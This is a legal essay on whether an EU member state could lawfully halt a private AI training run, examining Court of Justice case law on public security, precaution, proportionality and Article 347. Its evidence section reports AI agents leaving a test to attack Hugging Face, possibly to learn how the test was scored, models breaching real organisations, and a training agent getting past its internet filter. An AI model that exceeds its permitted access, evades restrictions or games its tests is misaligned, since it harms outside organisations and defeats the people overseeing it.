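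These cases support State A because the authorities acted on what the goods could do. An AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software is also objectively suitable for an attack, whatever its developer plans to sell. State A could ask the developer to explain how it will prevent misuse of the model, as Germany could ask exporters to prove civil use.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. Luxembourg and Germany were controlling goods leaving the EU, whereas State A would be interfering with a business that wants to operate inside it. It is also harder to inspect a model that doesn't exist yet than a machine or a drum of chemicals. Nobody can fully inspect the future model's abilities, though State A can partly overcome this by testing the latest checkpoint.

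### When other member states see no danger

The developer will tell the court that State B regards the same training as harmless. State A has a good answer in *Omega* (2004). Omega, a German company, ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn where customers shot at each other with laser guns. A British company supplied the equipment and the game concept. The Bonn police authority banned the game because it considered simulated killing an affront to human dignity, although the game was legal in Britain.

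The Court upheld the ban. According to its press release, a member state can't decide the scope of public policy alone, but it has some discretion over when to invoke it. Germany didn't have to show that other countries shared its view of human dignity.

State A may therefore be more cautious than its neighbours, but *Omega* does not let it act on less evidence. Nobody in that case disputed what happened in the laserdrome, only whether it was acceptable. State A and the developer would disagree about what the model will be able to do and whether anyone can contain it, which are questions of fact.

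A state loses this discretion if it tolerates the same conduct by its own nationals. In *Adoui and Cornuaille* (1982), Belgium had refused residence to two French women whom it suspected of prostitution. The Court held that Belgium could not treat their conduct as a sufficiently serious threat when it took no repressive or other genuine and effective measures against the same conduct by Belgians. If a domestic laboratory in State A is carrying out a similar training run, the ministry needs either to stop that run too or to explain why it is less dangerous.

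### Why a claim about the whole industry fails

Governments have lost most clearly when they presented an entire category of businesses or people as dangerous. In *Commission v Belgium*, Belgian law required private security firms to have a place of business in Belgium and their managers and most staff to live there. The government argued that any security firm could threaten public security because of the nature of the trade. The CJEU called this "obviously unfounded and, in any event, unproven". It added that the derogations allow a state to keep out people who are themselves dangerous, but not to exempt an economic sector from the Treaty.

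A general ban on training above a compute threshold rests on a similar claim, that every sufficiently large run is a threat. State A could reply that its claim is about what such runs produce, not who carries them out, and that Belgium offered no evidence. But a large run may produce a weather or protein model that is no use for hacking. An order against one named run avoids this problem, because the ministry only has to prove that this run is a threat.

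*Albore* (2000) sets an even more precise standard. Italy required foreigners, but not Italians, to get permission before buying land in areas of military importance. Two Germans bought property on the island of Ischia without this permission, and the registrar refused to record the sale. The Court held that merely referring to national defence could not justify the discrimination. Italy would have to show, for each area, that equal treatment would expose its military interests to "real, specific and serious risks" that it could not counter by less restrictive means.

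The Court wrote those words about a rule that discriminated by nationality, so State A may not have to meet that standard in full if its order is neutral. It should still prepare its case as if the full standard applied. A file that identifies the data centre, the model, the capability and how harm would occur satisfies *Albore* and makes every other argument easier.

Even a real security interest may not save a measure if the government can't show that the measure serves that interest. In the CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (2001), Greece required oil companies to hold emergency stocks. They could transfer this duty to a Greek refinery only if they had bought products from that refinery in the previous year. Greece relied on *Campus Oil*, and its dependence on imported oil was as real as Ireland's. But Koutrakos explains that the Court saw an economic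 aim behind the condition and thought Greece could have protected its stocks without the condition.

Hungary recently made a bolder argument in *Commission v Hungary* (C-829/24), claiming exclusive competence based on its sovereignty, national identity and national security. The case concerns a 2023 law that created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate organisations that served foreign interests. The CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026) summarises Advocate General Kokott's advice to reject Hungary's claim. She accepted that protecting democratic debate from foreign manipulation is a legitimate aim, but found some of the Office's powers disproportionate. The Office had broad discretion, and no court could review its investigations.

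The Court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026), the Hungarian parliament voted on 30 June to abolish the Office. That doesn't necessarily end the case, because the Court judges an infringement by the situation when the deadline in the Commission's formal warning expired. The Opinion doesn't bind the judges, but State A can take some encouragement from it, because Kokott was prepared to accept a fairly new kind of threat. Her objections concerned how much power the Office had and how little anyone controlled it.

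### How much proof an uncertain danger needs

No government can prove what a model will do before training ends, and by then it is too late to halt the run. State A will therefore invoke the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. The developer will cite two cases about genetically modified maize in which that principle did not help the government.

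Both cases concern MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, which the EU authorised in 1998. France suspended the use of its seeds in December 2007 and banned its cultivation two months later. In *Monsanto* (C-58/10 to C-68/10, 2011), the Court held that France could take emergency measures only under Article 34 of the EU regulation on genetically modified food and feed. That Article requires urgency and a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment. A government may not base such measures on a purely hypothetical risk, founded on assumptions that nobody has yet verified scientifically.

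In 2013 Italy sent the Commission new studies and asked for emergency measures, but the Commission saw no urgent need for them. Italy banned the maize anyway, and the European Food Safety Authority later found no new scientific evidence of danger in the studies. Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers planted the maize despite the ban and were prosecuted. In *Fidenato* (C-111/16, 2017), the Court ruled that a member state may not adopt such a ban unless a serious risk is evident. It also ruled that the precautionary principle, which appears in a separate EU food regulation, could not loosen the conditions in Article 34.

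If a court applied this standard to a halt order, State A would probably lose, because few experts would call the danger from a single unfinished model evident. But the Court's reason for being strict doesn't fit a training run. Genetically modified food goes through a full scientific assessment before the EU authorises it, so a state that bans it afterwards is contradicting that assessment. No EU body assesses an AI model before training starts.

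The Court was also interpreting the wording of one Article in one regulation. State A would rely on Article 52 of the Treaty, which does not require the risk to be evident. The Court's refusal to accept bare assumptions in the maize cases still applies, because it takes the same position under the Treaty.

*Commission v Denmark* (C-192/01, 2003) is closer on this point. Denmark had banned foods with added vitamins unless the population needed the extra nutrients. The Court allowed member states to act before a health risk was fully demonstrated where there were no harmonised EU rules. But it required a detailed assessment based on the most reliable scientific data available and the latest international research. If the assessment leaves real uncertainty and the possible harm is serious, the state may take precautions. Denmark lost because it had applied a general ban without examining each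 substance.

The Court extended this tolerance for uncertainty to freedom of establishment in *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes* (2009). Germany allowed only pharmacists to own pharmacies, which excluded DocMorris, a Dutch company. The Court upheld the rule and said that when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, a member state may act without waiting for the risk to become fully apparent.

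All these cases concern health or the environment. The Court has not clearly applied the precautionary principle to public security, and the developer can argue that a "genuine" threat must be more than possible. State A's best answer is *Campus Oil*, where Ireland had to show only that an oil crisis would be disastrous and that the country could not count on supplies, not that a crisis was coming. If the ministry fears a pathogen, it can also plead public health and rely directly on the pharmacy case.

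A halt order should therefore stand even without proof of the threat, as long as the ministry has assessed this particular training run and stated what it does not know. The ministry's file needs to include a dated technical assessment by relevant experts, and an opinion poll of AI researchers would not replace it.

National judges would do most of this weighing. Koutrakos finds no sign that judges abused this role in the few pre-Brexit British judgments he examined. In *Mabanaft* (2009), a case about oil stocks, the English Court of Appeal interpreted public security narrowly and examined necessity in detail, but did not replace the government's policy choice with its own. State A can hope for similar treatment if it documents its case thoroughly.

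### Evidence the ministry would rather keep secret

Some of State A's evidence may come from intelligence services, for example a report that a foreign state is trying to steal the model. State A cannot simply give the court a secret conclusion. In *Bukla* (C-26/25; CJEU press release, 2026), a man applied for a Hungarian settlement permit in 2020 on family grounds. A security agency issued an opinion declaring him a threat. It gave no reasons and relied on confidential information that neither he nor the immigration authority could see. The opinion bound the authority, which refused the permit and later banned him from the country for ten years.

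The Court requires that the person concerned learn at least the essence of the grounds, even if a judge has access to the full file. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) traces this position to judgments from 2013 and 2022. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which litigated on the subject for years. She writes that after the 2022 judgment, security agencies in several cases withdrew their finding of a threat rather than disclose the reasons for it.

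These were immigration and asylum cases, but the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects companies. The ministry should therefore make its own assessment rather than adopt an agency's conclusion. It should also tell the developer what the danger is in an open summary, even if the sources stay secret. If its case depends wholly on evidence it could never reveal, the ministry needs other evidence before it signs the order.

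### The file State A could assemble from 2026

A ministry drafting the order at the end of 2026 has far more evidence of a threat than it would have had a year earlier. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

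Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to the Anadolu Agency, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Because these breaches and the Hugging Face attack involved different developers, State A can argue that the problem is not confined to one company.

In September, The Next Web reported on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the tests before the model's release and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on the software supply chain of targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs were independent of one another, ten runs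 at the higher rate would produce at least one such attack about 97 per cent of the time.

State A can also cite the developers' own warnings, which a rival company will find hard to dismiss as uninformed. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified the model as its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, concludes that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological matters.

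The incident that best supports a halt order took place during training. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in other training of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Whichever incidents prompted the pause, a leading developer thought it sensible to stop training in response to a safety problem, which makes it harder to describe State A's order as irrational.

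All of this proves that the type of danger exists. State A must still prove that this run belongs to the type, and most of that evidence is in the developer's hands. The ministry should ask for:

- test results for the latest checkpoints, especially on hacking and biology;
- the developer's own forecast of what the finished model will be able to do, and the risk level it expects under its safety policy;
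- a description of the tools and network connections the model can use during training;
- records of any incident so far, and of who can copy the checkpoint.

Suppose a checkpoint halfway through training already matches a model that attacked outside targets in the British tests, and an inspector finds that the agents in State A's data centre can reach the internet. State A can then point to a specific threat and show how it could reach the state's own networks, which a court would probably accept. If the developer refuses to provide the checkpoint's test results, the ministry should record the refusal and rely on tests of the company's previous model.

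### What the developer will answer

The developer will first point out that other companies built the models in the file and trained them outside State A. Inferring from OpenAI's failures that this developer is dangerous resembles Belgium's argument about security firms. This objection is strong if the file contains only the public incidents, but much weaker if it also includes test results from the developer's own checkpoint.

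The developer will then dispute what the incidents show. The British tests took place in a simulation with safeguards off. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, which is a less alarming motive than a wish to do damage. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. State A can reply that a hospital whose network goes down suffers the same harm whatever the agent's motive, but it has to report these findings in its own assessment, because a judge who first hears of them from the developer will trust the rest of the file less.

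The developer can also point to disagreement among forecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in the spring of 2026, their median date for artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition, was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of about 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. A court can't choose between these forecasts, and State A's case should not depend on its doing so. A model that breaks into computer networks is dangerous long before it equals humans at everything, and its hacking skills can be measured now.

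The hardest objection for State A to answer is that the danger comes from using the model, not from training it. During pre-training, the model normally has no tools for acting on the outside world. The Hugging Face breach occurred during a test, and a criminal needs access to a finished model to misuse it. On this view, State A should regulate release instead of training.

Whether training itself threatens public security depends on the stage the run has reached. After pre-training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever succeeded. The model may write and run code, browse websites or work with other agents during these tasks. The incident of 20 September shows that a model can get past its restrictions during this training, so at this stage State A can truthfully say that training itself creates a threat.

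To halt a run still in pre-training, the ministry has to argue that the finished model will be dangerous and that it would not be safe to intervene any later. It could show, for instance, that thieves could copy the model as soon as it exists, that the developer plans to release it for public download, or that the engineers will connect it to tools within hours of finishing. Without such evidence, a judge may well accept that the model is worrying but still find that the threat has not yet arisen.

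## Making the order proportionate

If State A proves that the training run is a genuine threat, the court must still decide whether the order is proportionate, by asking whether a halt helps against that threat and whether a milder measure would have been enough. No court has ruled on an order to stop AI training, so the following assessment of State A's prospects is a prediction based on cases about other matters, such as dental clinics and 5G networks.

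### Whether the halt reduces the danger

The developer will say the order is pointless, because it can finish the same model in State B and criminals in State A can then misuse the model over the internet.

However, the Court of Justice does not require a measure to achieve its aim completely. *AGET Iraklis* (2016) concerned a Greek law that let the labour minister block mass redundancies, in this case at a company owned mostly by the French group Lafarge. The Court accepted that such a power was in principle suited to protecting workers because it could contribute to that aim. The Greek law failed for other reasons, but State A can rely on this part of the judgment to argue that its halt only has to reduce the danger.

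Delaying the training is a benefit if the ministry can use the time. In six weeks, the ministry could test the checkpoint, warn hospitals and grid operators about weaknesses the model can exploit, and wait for the Commission to answer its request for action. The order should list these steps with dates. It should also estimate how long the delay will last, because a judge may well call a halt useless if it delays training by only a few days.

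Moving the training run out of State A does reduce some local dangers. Agents can no longer get from the data centre into a neighbouring company's network through a shared connection. If the ministry suspects that a technician at the site works for a foreign intelligence service, moving the files puts them out of the technician's reach. But an agent with internet access can attack a hospital in State A from State B, and thieves who steal the model in State B can use it anywhere. State A should therefore claim a local benefit only for dangers that depend on the site. For theft, it needs some reason to think that State B's data centre is better guarded.

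The developer may also argue that State A should have waited for its neighbours. In *Alpine Investments*, the Court held that a member state's rules are not disproportionate merely because another state's rules are less strict. State A can also cite Advocate General Ćapeta's March 2026 opinion in *Elisa Eesti*, a case about Huawei equipment in an Estonian phone network. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports her view that the EU has no competence to determine what a member state's security requires. These authorities allow State A to act before its neighbours, but it must still show that doing so achieves something.

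A court would probably find the halt suitable if the order's stated aim is to delay the model and reduce named local risks, but probably not if the aim is to prevent the model from ever existing.

### Whether State A spares comparable runs

A measure is suitable only if the state pursues its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this requirement in *Hartlauer* (2009). Vienna and Upper Austria had refused to let Hartlauer, a German company, open dental clinics because they thought existing dentists met the need. Group practices of any size needed no permission, although they generally offered the same treatment and patients often couldn't tell the difference. The Court saw no reason why clinics would upset the planning of dental care if group practices did not, so it found the permission requirement inconsistent.

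State A has the same problem if it lets a similar run at a public laboratory continue. A court following *Hartlauer* would compare how dangerous the two runs are, looking at what their checkpoints can do, which tools the agents have and who can copy the files. Public ownership alone is not a relevant difference. State A could still justify exempting the laboratory if the laboratory's machines have no internet connection and it will not release the model. The ministry should record those facts in the file before the developer asks about them.

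Subsidies can also weaken State A's case. In *Gambelli*, the Court held that a state which encourages betting for the benefit of its treasury can't rely on the need to reduce betting to justify restrictions. The developer will cite this if State A pays for comparable training runs on a public supercomputer.

The developer may also point out that banks and hospitals in State A already use foreign models at least as capable as the unfinished one. State A can reply that those models have safeguards and their developers can cut off abusive users. That reply works only if the unfinished model lacks these protections, for instance because its agents are running without safeguards or the developer plans to publish the model for download.

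State A probably doesn't have to halt every large run on the same day. It can start with the most dangerous one, provided it has examined the others and applies the same criteria to them.

### Whether a milder step would be enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000) that a state may restrict a freedom on public security grounds only if less restrictive measures can't achieve the same aim. In *AGET Iraklis* the Court asked whether milder measures would have protected workers as effectively. State A therefore doesn't have to choose a less effective alternative, but it has to explain why each alternative would be less effective than its order.

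| Step | What the developer may still do | What the step can achieve | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Continue the run | Shows the ministry what the checkpoint can do | The run would finish before the inspectors have results |
| Security conditions, such as no internet access for agents | Continue, perhaps more slowly | Reduces the risk of escape and theft | The developer doesn't comply, or the danger lies in its plans for release |
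| Compute cap | Train up to a stated amount of computation | Prevents abilities that need more training | The checkpoint is already dangerous |
| Pause with a fixed end | Resume on a known date | Gives time for tests and repairs | Tests already show a danger that no repair can remove in time |
| Halt without an end date | Carry on its other business | Ends all dangers that depend on the run in State A | |

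Security conditions are the alternative most likely to defeat the order. If the ministry's main evidence is that agents in the data centre can reach the internet, the judge will ask why it didn't order the developer to disconnect them. State A has a good answer if the developer refused, or if inspectors need the machines stopped while they check every connection. Either reason supports a pause until the connection is closed, but not an indefinite halt.

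A compute cap can give the ministry time to test a model before training has to stop. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ a day, or 3.1 × 10²⁵ over a 90-day run. A cap of 2 × 10²⁵ would stop the run on day 58. If the ministry imposes the cap on day 45, it has almost two weeks to test the checkpoint while the run continues. A state that orders an immediate halt instead should be able to explain why letting the run continue for those two weeks was too dangerous.

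The halt should also cover only the activity that creates the danger. *The Notion of Necessity in the Law of the European Union* (Koutrakos, 2010) describes how, in *Campus Oil*, the Court let Ireland require importers to buy from its refinery, but only as much as was needed to secure the country's minimum needs and keep the plant in working order. By analogy, if the danger arises when agents practise tasks with tools, State A should stop that stage and let the developer keep testing the checkpoint for safety.

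If the developer suggests regulating the finished model instead, State A can argue that control after release would come too late. In *Église de scientologie*, a case on foreign investment, the Court accepted that a state may need to block a dangerous transaction at the outset because capital is hard to identify and stop once it has entered the country. It added that a duty to declare the investment might not be enough. Copies of a finished model are at least as hard to trace as capital.

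### How much allowance a court makes for uncertainty

State A will often be unsure how much a halt or a milder step would help. Bellenghi's *Emergency in the Legal Reasoning of the Court of Justice* shows that the Court allows for this uncertainty when health is at stake. During the mad cow disease outbreak, the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef. The Court relied on the scientific uncertainty to find the ban appropriate, and it set aside Britain's proposed alternatives because the risk was serious and urgent. It also accepted Belgium's travel restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

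This reasoning is most useful to State A if the ministry fears that the model could help someone make a pathogen. State A has less to cite for other threats. Bellenghi finds that the Court sometimes gives decision-makers similar freedom in other fields, but his examples are the Council's decision on relocating asylum seekers and the Commission's approval of state aid. Neither involved a government restricting free movement.

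Declaring an emergency would not supply a missing justification. In *AGET Iraklis*, the Greek court asked whether an acute economic crisis and very high unemployment could justify the law on redundancies, and the Court of Justice said no. Bellenghi concludes that an emergency may persuade the judges to interpret an existing ground more broadly but hardly ever gives a state a new one.

### What the developer must be able to know in advance

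*Église de scientologie* also shows that a state can lose because its law is badly drafted. French law required prior authorisation for any foreign investment "such as to represent a threat" to public policy, public health or public security. The system was fairly lenient, since the minister's silence for a month counted as consent. But investors could not tell which investments needed authorisation, so the Court held that the law breached the principle of legal certainty.

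The Greek law in *AGET Iraklis* had a similar defect. It required the minister to consider conditions in the labour market, the situation of the company and the interests of the national economy. The last criterion was an economic aim and therefore unacceptable. The other two were so general that employers couldn't know when the minister might refuse. Judicial review didn't fix this, because the law gave judges no precise criteria either.

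A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify whether earlier training counts toward it. Suppose State A sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer takes a checkpoint that has already used 8 × 10²⁴ and trains it with another 3 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold, but the new run alone is far below it. The law should also specify whether to include failed attempts and the computation used to generate training text, and how to treat chips that do many more operations a second at lower numerical precision.

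A "dangerous capability" trigger is much harder to draft. A law covering any model "capable of endangering public security" would repeat the French mistake. The law needs to specify the kind of test, who runs it and what result counts as dangerous. It could apply, for example, if a checkpoint attacks targets outside its assignment in more than 10 per cent of at least 100 simulated runs. The exact tasks can stay secret so the developer can't train the model to pass them.

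The law should also require tests at stated points during training, so that the developer knows when the trigger might apply. Tests go out of date quickly, so the ministry needs the power to revise the list by published decree.

The ministry should have the model evaluated by a government institute or by experts who disclose their interests, because many of the people best able to assess a large model work for rival AI companies. In *Hartlauer*, Upper Austria judged the need for a new clinic by asking local dentists, who were its potential competitors. The Court considered that this could affect the objectivity of the decision.

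The addressee of an order against one named run knows exactly what to stop, but the law behind the order should also be precise. The ministry might want to rely on a general police power to avert danger. The ban that the Court upheld in *Omega* rested on such a power. That helps State A, but the Court did not examine whether the power was too vague. The Greek minister also decided case by case, and his power still failed. A general police power may be enough for a short pause in an urgent case, but for anything longer, State A would be safer with a statute that defines the danger.

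### Business freedom, property and compensation

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they implement EU law. The Court explained in *AGET Iraklis* that a state does this when it restricts a Treaty freedom and then relies on a justification, so the Charter applies here. Any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate.

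Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, one of the weaker rights because public authorities may limit it in many ways in the public interest. The Court found that a power to block some redundancies did not affect the essence of this freedom, since employers could still make other redundancies. A developer that must stop one training run but can still sell its earlier models and train new ones is in a similar position. A company that only trains AI has a much better case that its freedom has been affected in essence if it is barred from all training.

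The right to property in Article 17 covers the developer's equipment and probably also its rights in the model. The closest pending case is *Elisa Eesti*. MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism* describes how Estonia required prior authorisation for network equipment, classified Huawei's as "high risk" and limited its use. The operator Elisa challenged the decisions. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) reports that Advocate General Ćapeta concluded that the Estonian rules fall within EU law even though they serve national security.

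In her opinion, such a ban limits the use of property but does not take it away. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company is in principle not entitled to compensation unless the national court finds the burden disproportionately heavy, which may be so even if the restriction was necessary.

Ćapeta also wants the state to identify a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat in each specific case, according to COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*. If the Court requires the threat to be "present", State A will find it harder to justify halting a training run by what the finished model might do. Courthouse News reported that Elisa welcomed the opinion and said general suspicion is not enough. The judgment was still pending in the autumn of 2026. In July, a Bucharest court suspended Huawei's challenge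 to its exclusion from Romania's 5G networks to await the judgment, according to Moise's *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (2026).

National courts can already order a state to pay. In June 2026, a Copenhagen court awarded the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal had gone beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

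A halt could quickly cost a similar amount. If 10,000 chips rent for €2 an hour each, a 30-day pause wastes up to €14.4 million. The loss is smaller if the developer uses the chips for other work, so an order that allows this is less likely to lead to compensation. The claim grows with the length of the halt. The data-centre operator may have a stronger claim than the developer if its client stops paying, because the operator did nothing to create the danger. An order to delete the checkpoint would come much closer to taking property, and State A should avoid one.

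Offering to pay part of the cost would not make an unnecessary halt proportionate, though it would make the burden look fairer.

### The three versions on the same facts

Suppose the run is halfway through its 90 days. The latest checkpoint has attacked outside targets in simulated tests. Agents at the site can reach the internet, and the developer has refused to disconnect them. The developer could free up 2,000 chips in State B, but the remaining work would take 225 days there instead of 45. A public laboratory in State A is training a much smaller model on isolated machines.

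| Test | Version 1: general ban above a threshold | Version 2: 30-day halt of the named run | Version 3: ban on the company training anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Reduces local risks, but new runs can start abroad | Removes the risk at the site and delays the model | Does most to prevent relocation, if State A can enforce it |
| Consistency | Good if the ban also binds public laboratories | Good, because the laboratory's run is less dangerous | Doubtful, because similar companies may continue |
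| Necessity | Weak, because the ban includes harmless runs | Fairly strong after the developer's refusal | Very weak, because the ban includes the company's safe runs |
| Legal certainty | Good if the law says how to count | Good if the underlying statute is precise | Depends on a clear definition of "training" |
| Charter rights | Serious limit for large developers | Moderate limit for a short time | May affect the essence of business freedom; compensation likely to be an issue |
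| Predicted outcome | Probably unlawful | More likely lawful than not | Very likely unlawful |

Version 1 could be more proportionate if the ban exempted runs that pass a safety test. The ministry would then have to assess each run, much as it does under Version 2. Version 3 deals best with relocation but is the hardest to justify as necessary, even before a court considers the Services Directive.

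The prediction for Version 2 depends heavily on the refusal. If the developer had disconnected the agents on the first day, the same halt would probably fail, unless the ministry could show another danger. The result would also change if 10,000 chips were available in State B, since the delay would then be too short to matter much.

### What to put in the order

A second Advocate General's opinion from 2026, in *Autovici*, deals with Lithuania's exclusion of two companies from public contracts on national security grounds. Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* summarises the conditions for such a decision: an individual assessment based on current information, a set duration with periodic review, a chance for the company to present evidence, written reasons and full judicial review. The opinion concerns procurement and does not bind the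 Court, but the conditions also suit a halt order.

State A would improve its chances by including these features:

- **Stated evidence.** The order summarises the ministry's technical assessment and explains why each milder step would fail.
- **A named run.** It identifies the checkpoint and the data centre, and lists the work that may continue.
- **A short renewable term.** Thirty days is easier to defend than an open-ended halt. Each renewal needs a new assessment.
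- **A hearing.** The French investment law gave companies 15 days to comment before the minister could order them to undo a transaction. For a training run, State A could impose a 48-hour pause and hear the developer during it.
- **Judicial review.** A judge can examine all the evidence, including classified material, and suspend the order quickly.
- **A condition for lifting it.** The order ends early if, for example, an independent inspector confirms that the agents can't reach outside networks.

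The condition for lifting the halt should concern the danger documented in the case file, not the risk assessments and other documents that the AI Act already requires.

The ministry should also avoid renewing the order on old evidence. Three 30-day terms would last as long as the whole training run in the example, so a court will treat repeated renewals of this kind as an indefinite halt. By the second term, the ministry should have run its own tests on the checkpoint and be able to tell the developer specifically what must change before training can resume.

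## Invoking Article 347 in an extreme crisis

State A may restrict a Treaty freedom on public security grounds, but the rest of EU law stays in force. By contrast, Koutrakos explains that a state that can rely on Article 347 TFEU may depart from the entire body of EU law, and that the Treaty does not limit the type of measure it may take. The developer could then no longer defeat the order by showing that Chapter V of the AI Act governs training, that Article 19 of the Services Directive protects its right to rent chips in State B, or that the 2018 data regulation protects the transfer of the checkpoint. Article 347 would make the most difference to an order not to train anywhere, which would very likely be unlawful in ordinary times.

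However, the Article covers only a few situations, and the Court of Justice has never accepted that a state was in one of them.

### What the Article says

Article 347 is a single sentence, and it begins with a duty. Member states must consult each other "with a view to taking together the steps needed" to prevent certain national measures from affecting the internal market. These are measures that a state "may be called upon to take" in one of four situations:

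- serious internal disturbances affecting the maintenance of law and order;
- war;
- serious international tension constituting a threat of war;
- the need to carry out obligations that the state has accepted in order to maintain peace and international security.

Article 347 uses the word "threat" only in connection with war. It doesn't mention a threat of internal disturbances, which is a problem for a government that wants to act before any occur. It doesn't mention disasters either.

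Article 222 TFEU, the solidarity clause, covers terrorist attacks on a member state and natural or man-made disasters there, and it requires the EU to help with every means it has. A catastrophe caused by an AI model fits "man-made disaster" better than the "internal disturbances" of Article 347. But Article 222 provides for joint help and does not allow a state to depart from EU law.

### Whether the Article grants a power

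Article 347 assumes that member states will take the measures it refers to and regulates the consequences, but it does not expressly allow them to take those measures. Koutrakos finds the drafting strikingly poor. He suggests that the words "called upon" acknowledge a duty that states already have as sovereigns, rather than confer a right on them. On the opposing view, member states gave up their freedom to act when they joined the EU, and Article 347 gives some of it back on certain conditions.

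On either view, State A may depart from EU law if one of the four situations exists. The difference would matter if State A had failed to consult the others. If the power comes from the Treaty, the developer can argue that consultation is a condition for using it, so an order issued without it has no protection. If State A had the power all along, failing to consult is a separate breach, and the order may still stand. The Court has not decided which view is right, so State A should consult.

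Article 347 also gives the ministry no powers under national law, so State A still needs a statute or a constitutional emergency clause that authorises the halt.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether a state may act alone. *Article 224 of the Treaty of Rome* (Stefanou and Xanthaki, 1995) compares their opinions. (Article 347 was numbered 224 until 1999 and 297 until 2009.) Kuyper thought it provided only for coordinated action, but most others thought the state concerned could decide for itself. They can point to Article 348, which allows the other member states to sue over the measures. That right would be useless if those states had already had to agree to them.

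State A must consult the other member states, but it doesn't need their consent. According to Smit and Herzog, whose commentary Stefanou and Xanthaki cite, a state may consult the others after it has acted, as soon as its security interests permit. State A could therefore stop the run first and consult the others later that day. The consultation may also be useful because it gives State A a formal occasion to ask State B not to host the run.

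### Why Article 346 is of little use

Article 346 is another security exception, and governments have relied on it much more often. It lets a state withhold information if the state considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A state may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material.

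The second part applies to products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958 and can change only unanimously. A commercial general-purpose model is not an arms product, even if someone could use it for an attack. Measures taken under this part also must not harm competition for products not intended for specifically military purposes. In a 2008 case, the Court refused to let Italy use this exception to buy Agusta helicopters without a tender when their military use was hardly certain. State A could rely on the exception only if the training run were producing a weapon, such as a targeting model for an army.

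The part about information is more useful, because State A may be able to withhold an intelligence report if the Commission asks why it halted the run. But State A would have to show that it needs to withhold the report. In *Commission v Austria* (2018), Austria had awarded a passport-printing contract to its state printing company without a tender, to keep sensitive data secret. The Court held that Austria could have protected the data by less restrictive means.

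The wording of Article 347 is also less favourable to State A than that of Article 346, which refers to what the state itself "considers" necessary. Article 347 contains no such words, so a court can more easily insist that the disturbance or the threat of war must really exist.

### The cases before 1994

Italy was the first member state to invoke the Article before the Court, in 1961. It defended its suspension of certain imports from other member states by referring to "specific events of an extremely serious nature", but did not analyse them further. Neither the Advocate General nor the Court addressed the argument.

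Stefanou and Xanthaki count eight cases up to 1995 in which the Article came up, usually as a minor point. In *Ugliola* (1969), a German employer refused to count an Italian worker's military service towards his length of employment. The German government argued that the Article reserved defence matters to the member states, but the Court found that it did not apply. In a 1989 case about Greek laws that prevented foreigners from owning land, Greece first raised the Article at the hearing, and the Court rejected the argument as too late. State A should therefore raise Article 347 from the start if it intends to rely on it.

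Ireland did not invoke the Article in *Campus Oil*, but the Commission commented on it, saying it could not see how restricting imports of petroleum products would remove a threat to oil supplies. The Commission thus expected a measure under the Article to help against the crisis that prompted it, and would expect the same of a halt order.

*Johnston* (1986) is the most important of these cases. The police in Northern Ireland had refused to renew Marguerite Johnston's full-time contract because they no longer wanted women to carry out armed duties. The United Kingdom argued that the Article gave it wide power to choose its measures. Johnston replied that the United Kingdom had not consulted the other member states, and that excluding women did nothing to resolve the conflict.

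The Commission accepted that the conflict in Northern Ireland could count as a serious internal disturbance. It had killed more than 2,000 people by then, so this concession doesn't lower the threshold by much. The Court decided the case under the directive on equal treatment and did not interpret the Article. But it said that the Treaty's security exceptions, including this one, cover exceptional and clearly defined cases and can't be read broadly. It also refused to treat a minister's certificate as conclusive proof that national security required the decision. State A therefore can't settle the matter by having a minister declare an emergency.

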